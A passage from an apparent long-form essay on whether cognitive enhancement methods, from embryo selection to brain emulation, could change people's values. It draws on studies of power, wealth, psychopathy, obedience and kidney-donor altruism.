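People should worry most about increasing intelligence by accepting a loss of reproductive fitness. That is harmless if the enhanced person only wants fewer children. But evolution may have favoured loyalty and guilt because they helped people live in groups, so someone who gave up fitness without knowing which traits it depended on could also lose some of their loyalty and guilt.

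Such a loss might go unnoticed at first. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell disease. A geneticist who studied only people in a country without malaria would see the harm and miss the benefit. Similarly, a variant might make people gentler with those who depend on them but slightly lower their test scores, and a study of test scores would detect only the lower scores.

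Some evidence suggests that harmful mutations matter more than trade-offs. The variants that Schwaba and colleagues linked to personality cluster in genes where damaging mutations are unusually rare, which suggests that evolution has been removing them. Other researchers have found the same for cognitive function. Variants for higher intelligence also tend to go with a longer life; de la Fuente and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25. If high intelligence usually came with serious biological harms, bright people's genes would probably look less healthy than this. But longevity doesn't measure kindness, so high intelligence could still make people's motives worse without harming their health.

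### Is human intelligence limited by value drift?

The LessWrong writer bhauth proposes a motivational drawback of this kind in *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* (2023). The post considers two explanations for why people aren't more intelligent. One is that a very capable brain needs unusually precise genes, which mutations make rare. The other, which bhauth prefers, is that a human mind improves itself during a long childhood, and the more it does so, the further its goals move from those that evolution set, until the drift outweighs the benefit of the extra ability.

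Bhauth argues against the first explanation by pointing out how much very intelligent people differ. Some can't picture objects in three dimensions, and others can't remember faces. If high intelligence required one precise genetic design, bhauth would expect very intelligent people to be more alike.

That seems like weak evidence. Many thousands of variants affect the brain, so two people with few harmful ones could still carry different ones. One person might have a harmful variant that affects memory for faces and little else.

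Bhauth also speculates that the mind adjusts to its surroundings. In a safe place with plenty of food, children might take longer to develop and become more intelligent, and as adults have fewer children and more obsessive hobbies. Bhauth notes that this resembles some countries today, but presents the idea only as a possibility.

Even if bhauth is right, the drift is away from reproduction. A childless mathematician who spends every weekend building model railways has drifted far from what evolution selected for but endangers no one. Some drift would even be welcome, such as caring about foreigners who will never return the favour. The hypothesis is alarming only if people who come to care less about having children and status also come to care less about other people.

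Researchers could test this by comparing siblings, to see whether the more intelligent one more often pursues aims unrelated to survival or family, after allowing for the extra years that bright people spend in education. They could also check whether more intelligent people's brains take longer to mature. The most direct evidence would come from people whose enhancement consisted only of removing harmful mutations. Their aims should become more unusual as their intelligence rises if bhauth is right, but stay about as varied as everyone else's if mutations are the real limit. None of these tests would show whether enhanced people were kind, so researchers would need to measure that separately.

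### Implants, new neurons and reopened learning

For brain implants, the nearest human evidence comes from deep brain stimulation. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease, and a device sends electrical pulses through them. A common target is the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement but also connects to circuits for motivation. Doctors have reported that some patients became apathetic after the operation and others became impulsive or manic. In some cases the behaviour improved when doctors changed the stimulation settings.

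Experts disagree about how common such changes are. Parkinson's disease itself affects mood and motivation. Doctors usually reduce patients' dopamine drugs after the operation, which can cause apathy, and the drugs themselves can cause compulsive gambling. Some neuroethicists argue that the fear of personality change rests largely on a few case reports, and that too few researchers have assessed personality properly before and after surgery. Others point out that patients and their families describe such changes, and that a questionnaire may miss what a spouse notices.

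An implant for intelligence would probably affect motives less than this, because it would mainly connect areas of the cortex involved in thinking, and its designers could avoid the deep structures. However, Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect would need more than a million connections, while a deep-brain electrode has only a handful of contacts. The brain would reorganise itself around those connections over months or years, and nobody knows whether the person's priorities would change along with their thinking. Electrodes also wouldn't reproduce the two-way signals between neurons that help to regulate learning.

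If two people's brains were linked so that signals passed directly from one to the other, feelings might pass too. That could increase sympathy between the two, but it could also let a dominant partner's ambitions shape the other's.

Added neural tissue is harder to judge. The 100 million neurons that Benson-Tilsen suggests would be about 0.1% of the brain's total, and surgeons could place them away from the deep structures. But the operation would be complex, and damage to the frontal lobes can make people tactless or reckless. The new neurons also wouldn't have been shaped by the person's childhood. They would have to learn from the existing neurons, which is reassuring if the person is already decent.

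Gene editing in adults would have the same kinds of side effects as germline engineering, but they would be weaker, for the same reasons that it would raise intelligence less. The recipient's character would also have formed before the treatment. But the editing tools might damage DNA in cells anywhere the treatment reached.

Benson-Tilsen also considers a drug-like method that would use the body's own signalling molecules to switch on larger genetic programmes in an adult brain. One aim would be to restore a child's ability to learn. He says he hasn't looked into it enough to know whether it makes sense, and that nobody knows what harm it might do. People also learn much of what they care about in childhood, so an adult whose brain became that impressionable again might learn mathematics very quickly but might also pick up new values from the people around them.

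### Why an emulation could lose its values first

Every method so far begins with a working human brain. A team building an emulation has to make a brain work from scratch, which is the main reason Benson-Tilsen expects more value drift from emulation than from any other method.

He argues that the structures beneath the cortex have an especially large role in what people value, and that their physiology is more varied than the cortex's. The cortex repeats similar circuits over a large area, so a good model of one part helps with modeling the rest, while the deeper structures would need much more separate research. A team could therefore accurately model the parts of the brain most involved in reasoning before it could model those most involved in values.

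The team would then have to fill the gaps by copying whatever it could from the scanned brain and adjusting the rest until the emulation worked. Upbringing and ordinary human feelings shape those details in a child, but in the emulation they would be shaped by whatever passed the team's tests. If the tests consisted of puzzles and conversation, the team might accept an emulation that reasoned like the original person and described their affection for their children convincingly, but no longer felt it in a way that guided its choices.

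Scientists poorly understand the processes in neurons that take more than about five seconds, and moods and the formation of habits take much longer than that. An emulation that got these slow processes wrong might behave normally for an afternoon but have an unrecognizable personality by the end of the month.

This argument applies only to early or imperfect emulations. But a team under commercial pressure would probably have a useful emulation long before a perfect one, and would be tempted to run it.

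### Which methods would change motives most?

Benson-Tilsen's overview includes a table that rates each method for value drift, though he stresses that he made up the numbers. The ranking below runs from the least expected drift to the most, comparing the methods at the largest gain each could plausibly produce. Only emulation's position comes from him, and the rest is inferred from the evidence above.

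| Rank | Method | Main way motives could change | Confidence in the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embryo selection | Pleiotropy, over a gain of a few IQ points | High |
| 2 | Gene editing in adults | Weakened pleiotropy, damaged DNA | Moderate |
| 3 | Germline engineering, up to levels that living people have reached | Pleiotropy, over a large gain | Moderate |
| 4 | Added neural tissue | Surgical damage, poorly integrated neurons | Low |
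| 5 | Germline engineering to about 7 SDs | Pleiotropy, failures outside the observed range | Low |
| 6 | Implants within one brain | Reorganisation around a million or more new connections | Low |
| 7 | Links between two brains | One person's feelings and aims influencing the other's | Low |
| 8 | Signalling molecules that reopen childhood learning | Relearning of values in adulthood | Very low |
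| 9 | Whole-brain emulation | Badly modelled deep structures, gaps filled by trial and error | Fairly high |

The two ends of the ranking are the most secure. A few IQ points can't change motives much when the correlations are this small, and emulation is the only method that has to rebuild the sources of motivation. The order in the middle could easily be wrong. One good trial that measured how implant patients treated other people, before surgery and for several years afterwards, might move implants up or down by several places.

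How much an enhancement is likely to change someone's motives is also a separate question from how easily the change could be reversed. Doctors can switch off an implant, while a person with an engineered genome has it for life. But switching off an implant may not undo years of reorganisation in the brain, and a patient who has come to care less about other people may see no reason to agree to it.

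## Would good motives survive great power and long reflection?

Even if an enhancement left a kind person's feelings and drives as they were, the person's situation would change, perhaps enormously, from the one in which their motives formed. They could do things that nobody had been able to do before and think through in a week what takes others a year, and other people might come to depend on them.

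### Values outside familiar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital cash, argues that human values may be reliable only in conditions like those that formed them. He starts from a known weakness of machine learning. A program trained to recognise animals in daylight photographs may do well on new daylight photographs but badly on ones taken at night, a change of conditions that engineers call distributional shift. It may also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. Human values also come from a limited range of experience, and Dai sees no reason to think they lack similar weaknesses.

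The comparison made him trust humans much less. He had thought people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and often behave badly outside it.

Dai is mainly concerned about AI that does what people ask. It might give its users so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up and applying their values produced more or less random answers. It might also invent pleasures they couldn't resist, or supply wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. Strongly enhanced people might face all of these problems without AI, because they could invent the pleasures and arguments themselves. A kind doctor knows what to do for a frightened patient, but after enhancement she might discover a cheap way to make everyone on Earth less aggressive.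 She couldn't tell from decades of kindness to patients whether to release it.

It is hard to say what it would mean for someone's values to be wrong. If a program labels a photograph of a dog as a wolf, we can check the label against the animal, but we have no similar way to show that a newly powerful person's values have gone wrong if they turn out to love commanding others. One standard is whether their earlier self would have approved. The people under their command can object even if the philosophical question remains open.

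Another objection is that people can reason carefully when their snap judgements may well go wrong, as in strange circumstances. Careful reasoning has worked far from the conditions in which humans evolved, and people can stop and think when it conflicts with their gut feelings. Dai accepts that this gives some protection. But reasoning and feeling can go wrong together, as when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, and he suggests that other people exploited this in Nazism and cults. Enhancement would make people better at reasoning, but it would also expose them to more persuasive arguments, including ones they think of themselves.

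Nobody has measured how much a person's circumstances can change before their values stop working. But people sometimes gain power suddenly, so psychologists can study at least one such change.

### What happens when researchers hand out power

It is hard to tell from history whether power corrupts, because selfish people may be the ones who seek it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, ran two such experiments with business students at a Swiss university.

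In the first, 478 students took part and 162 of them became leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide points, worth real money, with followers in the same room. A leader with one follower could keep the default of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which was to take an extra 150 at a total cost of 180. The researchers estimated these chances that a leader would make a selfish choice:

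| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Some of this could happen without any change in motives. The fourth option tripled what a selfish leader could gain. The milder selfish option took 60 points in total whether a leader had one follower or three, so a single follower lost all 60 while three followers lost only 20 each. A leader might refuse to take 60 points from one person but be willing to take 20 from each of three. But whether the motives or only the incentives changed may not matter much to the people under a leader, since real power also brings larger rewards and spreads the harm more thinly.

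In the second experiment, the students first said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% said a leader should choose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions each. All began with one follower, but 72, picked at random, got two more after five rounds and an extra, very selfish option after ten.

Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while for low-power leaders it stayed around 14%.

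Leaders who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This suggests that a good record may predict how people begin better than it predicts how they change, which should worry anyone who plans to choose a team of enhanced researchers by their past conduct. Power also had more than twice as much effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone.

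DeCelles and colleagues found a more hopeful result in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They studied moral identity, roughly how central being a good person is to someone's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and the others less alert.

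The two results are hard to reconcile fully. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so perhaps selectors should look for moral identity. But DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders actual control over other people's money. Bendahan and colleagues also criticise earlier experiments in which people only imagined or remembered having power. Their results probably deserve more weight in predicting what an enhanced person would do with actual power.

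Power may also affect how people think about right and wrong. In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues varied the same two kinds of power, again with real payouts, and found that leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning.

*Interpersonal Power* (2013), a research review, points out that power doesn't always have bad effects. It describes power as freeing people to express themselves, so its effects may depend on the person. If power mostly reveals existing motives, sincerely kind people should stay kind when they gain it. But until then, they can be hard to tell apart from people who behave well because others are watching.

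Leaders in the second Swiss experiment earned about $59 on average and could at worst reduce some strangers' pay. Their situation was far closer to everyday life than what Dai has in mind, but it still changed how people behaved considerably.

### Are richer people less kind?

Wealth provides a longer test, since rich people live for years with options that others lack. Early research suggested that they become less kind. Across four studies in *Having less, giving more*, lower-class participants were more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful, apparently because they felt more compassion and cared more about equality. In 2012, Piff and colleagues added field studies in which richer people behaved less ethically. But *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two preregistered replications of those field studies, and neither found the effect.

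Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, tested people who didn't know they were in a study. They chose 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor households, with about €27,000, in a medium-sized Dutch city. Each household received an envelope addressed to someone else. People could see through the envelope that it held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Rich households sent on 81% of the envelopes and poor households 38%.

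Rich people's lesser need for money explains only part of the gap. When the envelope held a card, which was useless to anyone but the grandson, rich households returned 86% and poor households 48%. For these envelopes, the gap was still 31 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the distance to a mailbox and the time since payday, and they checked that postal workers weren't keeping the letters. Poor households became less likely to return an envelope with each week after payday, which suggests that financial pressure made helping harder. In another version, the grandfather wrote that his grandson was struggling to pay his bills, and poor households returned 53%.

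Larger datasets show a much smaller difference. *Social class and prosociality* (2025) combined 1,106 results from 471 studies. These covered 2.34 million people and showed that higher-class people were slightly more helpful to others, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), whose researchers led the work. NDTV's *Can Money Buy Morality?* (2025) reports a similarly modest link in a study of more than 80,000 people in 76 countries. The difference may also depend on the kind of help. *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* (Ellwood, 2022) describes research in which higher-status people gave more money but less time.

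So there is little reason to think that comfort and extra options usually make people unkind. But these studies compare people who are already rich or poor, and kinder people may be more likely to become rich. Wealth is also a mild kind of power. A rich household can't do much to the owner of a lost letter, and rich people in the Netherlands answer to the same courts as everyone else. An enhanced person who slowly grew rich from inventions would be in a similar position. One who suddenly controlled other people's lives, with nobody able to object, would be closer to the Swiss leaders. A whole group in that position might also entrench itself.

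### Would kind people still agree after much longer thought?

Enhancement would also make people far more able to think about what they want. Suppose two kind people who agree about nearly everything each spend the equivalent of a thousand years refining their values. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people would still want the same things after such reflection.

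Carlsmith starts with a common argument about AI. If a very powerful AI has goals slightly different from ours and searches hard enough for the best outcome by its own standards, it may choose one that is worthless to us. This could happen because two sets of values can agree in familiar cases but differ in extreme ones. He points out that nothing in the argument is specific to AI, so if it is sound, it may also apply to many pairs of humans.

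Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, but further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Under nearly all moral theories, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, because people built the theories to fit such cases. Taken to extremes, the theories lead to very different worlds. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible after subtracting suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would cure malaria, but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with blissful minds and a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty.

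Most people have conflicting motives instead of a tidy theory, and Carlsmith argues that how they settle the conflicts can depend on small details. He contrasts this with factual reasoning, where an engineer with wrong beliefs about steel will eventually see a bridge fall down. Nothing comparable happens to someone who reflects their way to bad values. People also often care more about some people than others. Two devoted parents may each want the best for their own children, and further thought wouldn't necessarily make either care as much about the other's.

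Carlsmith considers, without endorsing, the bleak conclusion that only one's own values can be trusted. A person who accepted it would have to distrust everyone else, and then their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. He thinks plenty of people with great power would do far better than an AI with a worthless goal. A commenter adds that ordinary population growth also brings more people whose values differ from one's own, and doubts that people today would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion.

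### How much would a small disagreement cost?

A simple calculation shows when small differences matter. Suppose Ann and Ben each score a million possible futures. Their scores follow bell curves and agree closely, with a correlation of 0.9. Ann then picks the future she scored highest.

The highest of a million scores on a bell curve is, on average, about 4.86 SDs above the mean, so Ann's favourite future scores about 4.86 on her scale. On Ben's scale, the same future averages 0.9 × 4.86, or about 4.38. Ben's own favourite would score about 4.86 on his scale, so when Ann chooses, he loses 10% of what he could have gained over an average future. Only about six of the million futures would score above 4.38 on his scale.

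If enhancement let Ann search a billion futures, her favourite would score about 6.1 and Ben would give it about 5.5. His loss would still be 10%, but he would do better than when she could search only a million. If they compromised on the future with the highest combined score from the original million, each would get about 4.74, a loss of only 2.5%, so with values like these they would have little reason to fight.

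But this result depends on the bell curves. Now suppose that Ben cares only about wellbeing, which still follows a bell curve, while Ann cares about wellbeing plus religious devotion. Devotion is heavy-tailed, meaning that most futures contain fairly similar amounts of it but a few contain enormous amounts. It follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that Ann's and Ben's scores still correlate at 0.9.

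To Ann, the devotion in the most devout of the million futures would typically be worth as much as about 33 SDs of wellbeing, while the wellbeing in the happiest would be worth only about 5. She would therefore choose almost entirely by devotion, and wellbeing in her favourite future would average only about 0.12 SD above the mean. Ben could have had 4.86 SDs above the mean, so he would lose more than 97% of that gain.

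The 0.9 correlation alone isn't enough to tell these two cases apart. The same arithmetic applies to one person before and after enhancement. If a woman's later values correlated at 0.9 with her earlier ones, her earlier self might be almost completely satisfied with her later choices or find them nearly worthless, depending largely on whether she had come to want something new that she could never get enough of.

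It would be much safer if Ann needed only a certain amount of devotion. The extreme futures would then no longer attract her, and she could choose among the rest by wellbeing. Carlsmith considers a similar hope, that people will eventually have enough for themselves and let their more impartial concerns decide what happens to everything else. He regards this as another convenient assumption that needs evidence.

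In both cases, Ann also chooses for everyone. Carlsmith thinks people manage to live together partly because, with checks and balances, they don't have to find out what each would do with that much power.

### Might careful thinkers converge?

The hopeful reply is that reflection tends to make people's moral views more alike. Many moral disagreements rest partly on disagreements about facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime or whether fish feel pain, and more intelligent people should be able to settle more of these. People also start with similar bodies and feelings. If there are moral truths that reasoning can discover, careful thinkers should move toward them from different starting points, much as astronomers in different countries agree on the distance to the Moon.

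Despite his pessimism, Dai finds it plausible that explicit reasoning can eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and enough friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for a small fraction of people who are especially good at it. Strong enhancement would presumably make that fraction larger, so this part of his view favours enhancement, as long as nobody does anything irreversible in the meantime.

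Carlsmith calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", which allows that it may be true. As an example of disagreement, he cites Yudkowsky's view that a future would lose nearly all its value if people repeated one perfect experience forever, or lived in simulations without contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends, given their values, would accept such futures. Further thought might change their minds, or Yudkowsky's, but nobody has shown that it would.

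Agreement wouldn't prove that anyone was right, either. People can agree on a terrible conclusion because they share a blind spot or because they all listened to the same brilliant speaker.

### Arguments that explain values away

Evolutionary debunking arguments, which use a value's evolutionary origin as grounds for doubting it, could sharply change a reflective person's values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine what these arguments mean for AI alignment, but an enhanced human could find them just as persuasive as an AI might.

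They illustrate the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In a debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. It favoured values that helped people have surviving children, whether or not those values were correct, so on this argument people have no good reason to trust them.

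Some versions target only particular values, and they could affect conduct in very different ways. Dale and Saad cite philosophers who use them against egoism, the desire for retribution, the preference for one's own species, and moral rules that don't depend on consequences. A person who gave up egoism or vengeance would probably treat others better. But someone who decided that the ban on killing innocent people was just a leftover instinct might kill when doing so seemed likely to save more lives. Someone who stopped favouring humans over other animals might treat animals much better, but other people would have less reason to trust that person with power over humanity.

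The most ambitious debunking argument concludes that all our values are deeply and irreparably mistaken. It would leave us no way to choose replacements, because any choice would rely on judgements the argument had discredited. Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments extremely controversial, and think the global versions are arguably the least plausible. When an argument would overturn so much of what someone believes, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to rebuild all those beliefs, though even an unsound argument can change people.

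Human feelings provide some protection against debunking arguments. A mother who learns that evolution explains her love for her son will almost certainly go on loving him, because her love never depended on an argument. If enhancement leaves such feelings alone, debunking arguments will probably have less effect on how people treat their friends and family than on their abstract views about strangers and future generations. But a very powerful person's abstract views could affect far more people than their treatment of friends and family does.

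### Should instinct or reasoning have the last word?

In a discussion of Dai's ideas, one critic argued that the danger comes from reflection and that instincts guard against it. If someone's grand theory of society requires a whole class of people to die to bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that this is wrong is a better guide than the theory.

Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a very narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious, and asked whether the player may switch the game off after saving it. He also asked whether it matters if the player never intends to restart it, or if another computer is running an identical copy. Instinct doesn't help much with these questions. Leaving the game running isn't automatically the safe choice, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

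He later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other. An enhanced person could adopt this as a rule, acting on a startling conclusion only when both supported it and otherwise waiting. The rule would have prevented the killing in the critic's example. It would be less useful when the person had no instinct about the matter or had to decide immediately.

Dai has also proposed a way to protect people while they reflect. Emulated people could live together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, away from manipulators and sudden changes, and an AI could take guidance from their conclusions. One critic would often rather trust real people who are in a situation than sheltered people who reason about it from afar. A defender answered that the sheltered people could choose any experiences they thought would improve their judgement.

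Something similar might work for enhanced people with biological brains. They could spend several years in ordinary work, among friends, before anyone gave them authority over others. That would give their moral development time to catch up with their intelligence. But most of the Swiss students with high power didn't do what they had earlier said a responsible leader should do. So other people would need to keep watching them once they had authority, and be able to take it away.

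## How widely do people differ in their concern for others?

People vary widely in how much they care about others, and researchers know more about the middle of the range than about either extreme. How much a person cared about others before being enhanced would partly determine how closely others would need to watch them afterward.

### What people give away when they could keep it

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, gets some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. The players usually don't learn each other's identities, so a dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

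How much people give depends heavily on the set-up. Giving falls by about half when the procedure hides each dictator's choice even from the experimenter. In one experiment where dictators could see the recipient and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52%. Women give about 4 percentage points more than men, a small gap compared with the differences within each sex.

In most versions, the most selfish thing a dictator can do is keep everything, but some experimenters also let dictators take money from the recipient. Engel found no significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed his data in 2014 and found that the option clearly reduced giving. Some dictators may give a little because they don't want to make the worst choice available, and feel free to keep everything when there is a worse one. The Swiss students who led others also chose selfishly more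 often when they had an extra, more selfish option.

Keeping $10 from an anonymous student isn't the same as harming someone, so the 36% figure doesn't show how many people are dangerous. A person who keeps the money may still look after a sick neighbour for years. The game also can't distinguish someone who is stingy from someone who would rob the other player.

### How common is psychopathy?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose typical features include deceit, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse, often behind superficial charm. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies with 11,497 participants, none of them from prisons or clinics. The share of psychopaths ranged from 0% to 21% between samples. The combined estimates were:

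| Studies or participants | Prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Strictest instrument (PCL-R or a version of it) | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Workers in certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |

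The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) is the standard test for psychopathy in prisons. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items, for a total of up to 40 points. The usual threshold is 30. Because researchers developed the test with prisoners, some items concern juvenile delinquency, broken parole and the variety of crimes a person has committed. The test therefore measures callousness combined with crime better than callousness alone, and a callous person who has never been in trouble with the police will score lower than an equally callous burglar.

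Most of the other instruments are self-report questionnaires, and for some of them the cutoff partly determines in advance what share of people will be counted. Several studies count anyone who scores more than 2 standard deviations above the average of a reference group. On a bell curve, that is about 2.3% of people, however kind or cruel the population is. One study set its cutoff at 1.5 standard deviations, which would be about 6.7%.

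The choice of participants also explains some of the gap. Researchers used the PCL-R mostly in community samples, where other studies also tend to find less psychopathy. Once Sanz-García and colleagues accounted for the type of sample, the effect of the instrument was just short of statistical significance. The high figure for organisations comes from only three studies of 668 people in total, including managers, purchasing staff and advertising workers.

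The 1% share assumed in earlier calculations is therefore close to the strictest estimate, but the true figure could be several times higher. At 4.5%, the chance that a random team of twenty includes at least one psychopath would be 60% instead of 18%. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022) also describes a growing literature that treats psychopathy as an extreme of normal personality. If so, there is no natural boundary between psychopaths and other people, and the share depends on where researchers set the cutoff, as it would for tall people.

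Psychopathy is associated with serious harm. About 16% of male prisoners and 10% of female prisoners in North American samples reach the PCL-R threshold for psychopathy, as do about 28% of people who have committed homicide. But more than 70% of those killers did not reach the threshold.

### Indifference and malevolence

In *The dark core of personality* (2018), Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler argue that psychopathy and several other "dark" traits share a common core, which they call the dark factor, or D. D is a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or maliciously causing harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. They tested the idea with questionnaires on nine traits, including egoism, narcissism, spitefulness and sadism. Their statistical model separated what all the answers had in common from what was specific to each trait, and it supported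 a single general factor.

According to *Dark Factor of Personality*, a later paper on the theory, people with high D may be indifferent to the harm they cause, or malevolent. Indifferent people may hardly notice the harm, which the paper links mainly to psychopathy, or notice it and not care, which is more typical of Machiavellianism. Sadists are malevolent because they get something out of the harm itself.

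The difference between indifference and malevolence matters for safety. An indifferent person hurts others when they gain from it, so a good salary and a credible threat of prison can keep them harmless for life. If enhancement made honest work far more profitable for them than fraud, they might become less dangerous, provided somebody could still punish them. A malevolent person would give up some money to see someone suffer, so money doesn't remove their motive, and other people have to prevent them from acting on it.

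Moshagen and Hilbig also point out that people with high D see their harmful behaviour as justified. A more intelligent person could presumably think of better justifications, and might convince others as well as themselves.

These results don't show how many people are malevolent. D is a continuous score with no threshold for danger, and the questionnaires depend on honest answers even though deceit is one of the traits they measure. Manipulative people have a reason to understate such traits, while others may exaggerate them for fun. If 1% of people were sadistic and another 2% ticked the sadistic answers as a joke, the survey result would be 3%. Even an honest answer about enjoying other people's pain is weak evidence of whether someone would ever torture anyone.

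### Ordinary people who do terrible things

Many people who do grave harm are neither malevolent nor especially indifferent. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's first published experiment on obedience, from the early 1960s, an experimenter told each of 40 men to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake and the victim was acting, but 26 of the 40 went on to the maximum of 450 volts. Critics have argued that some participants saw through the deception, and that the experimenter put more pressure on participants than Milgram's account suggests. Still, many participants were visibly distressed, which is hard to explain if they thought the shocks were fake or didn't care about the victim.

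History provides worse examples, with real victims. Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men who shot tens of thousands of Jews in occupied Poland. Before its first massacre, in 1942, the commander offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to the task, and only about a dozen stepped forward. The historian Christopher Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot eventually avoided it. Even at the 7.9% rate for men in the table, the battalion would have had about 40 psychopaths, far too few to explain how many took part.

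Obedience, conformity and loyalty to comrades drew in men who would probably have passed most tests of character. Ideology can have a similar effect. Someone who believes that a group threatens everyone he loves may kill its members out of concern for his own family and country, and might give generously to a compatriot in a dictator game.

The share of people who would do harm under bad leadership is much larger than the share with a dangerous personality, and it changes more easily. In one of Milgram's variations, two actors posing as participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 men went on to the maximum shock. An obedient person's behavior after enhancement would depend heavily on who gave the orders and whether anyone nearby refused.

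### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Psychologists who study extreme kindness often focus on people who donate a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* (2026), a paper on children's moral choices, gives estimates of about 4,000 such donations in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2022. The US figure is roughly one person in 80,000. Far more people may care as much about strangers but have a medical condition that rules them out or have never thought of donating.

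*Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), by Abigail Marsh and colleagues, reports that such donors had a larger right amygdala, a region involved in emotion, than other people. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*, this region also responded more strongly when donors saw frightened faces, and they recognised fear more accurately than the 20 people in the comparison group. Earlier studies had found the opposite pattern in psychopaths, so Marsh and colleagues suggest that both groups belong to one "caring continuum".

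These brain differences are only suggestive because there were so few participants, but a later experiment points the same way. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (2019) compared brain scans of people waiting for a painful stimulus with scans of the same people watching a stranger wait for one. The two patterns of brain activity were more alike in kidney donors than in others.

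A much larger study, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023), compared 207 ordinary people with 347 altruists, including 132 who had given a kidney to a stranger. The rest had given a kidney to someone they chose, donated bone marrow or part of their liver, risked their lives in a rescue or done humanitarian aid work. The trait that most consistently set the altruists apart was honesty-humility, a reluctance to exploit other people for personal gain. Five of the six groups of altruists scored higher on it than the ordinary people. The exception was the liver donors, of whom there were only 12.

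The researchers also asked 275 of the participants how much money they would give up for people at different social distances. Someone lists the 100 people closest to them, from the closest at number 1 to a near-stranger at number 100. The amount they would give up for person number N roughly follows

amount = starting value ÷ (1 + k × N)

where a larger k means that concern falls faster with distance. For those who had given a kidney to a stranger, the model implied a k about a quarter as large as for ordinary people. As an illustration, take a starting value of $85. With a k of 0.06, a person would give up about $12 for number 100. With a k of 0.015, they would give up $34.

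Four of the groups, including the kidney donors, also reported less personal distress in emergencies. Extreme altruists notice suffering and value the other person's welfare, but stay calm enough to act. Unusually strong distress doesn't seem to be why they help. Medical screening may explain part of the lower distress, since it could exclude anxious volunteers.

Kidney donors' moral views offer some evidence on whether a very kind genius might sacrifice some people to help a larger number. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 donors with 58 similar people. Donors agreed more strongly than the comparison group that we should help others impartially, but not that it is acceptable to harm some people for the greater good. That is encouraging, although nobody knows whether their reluctance would survive the arguments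 an enhanced mind could produce.

### How much of the difference is genetic?

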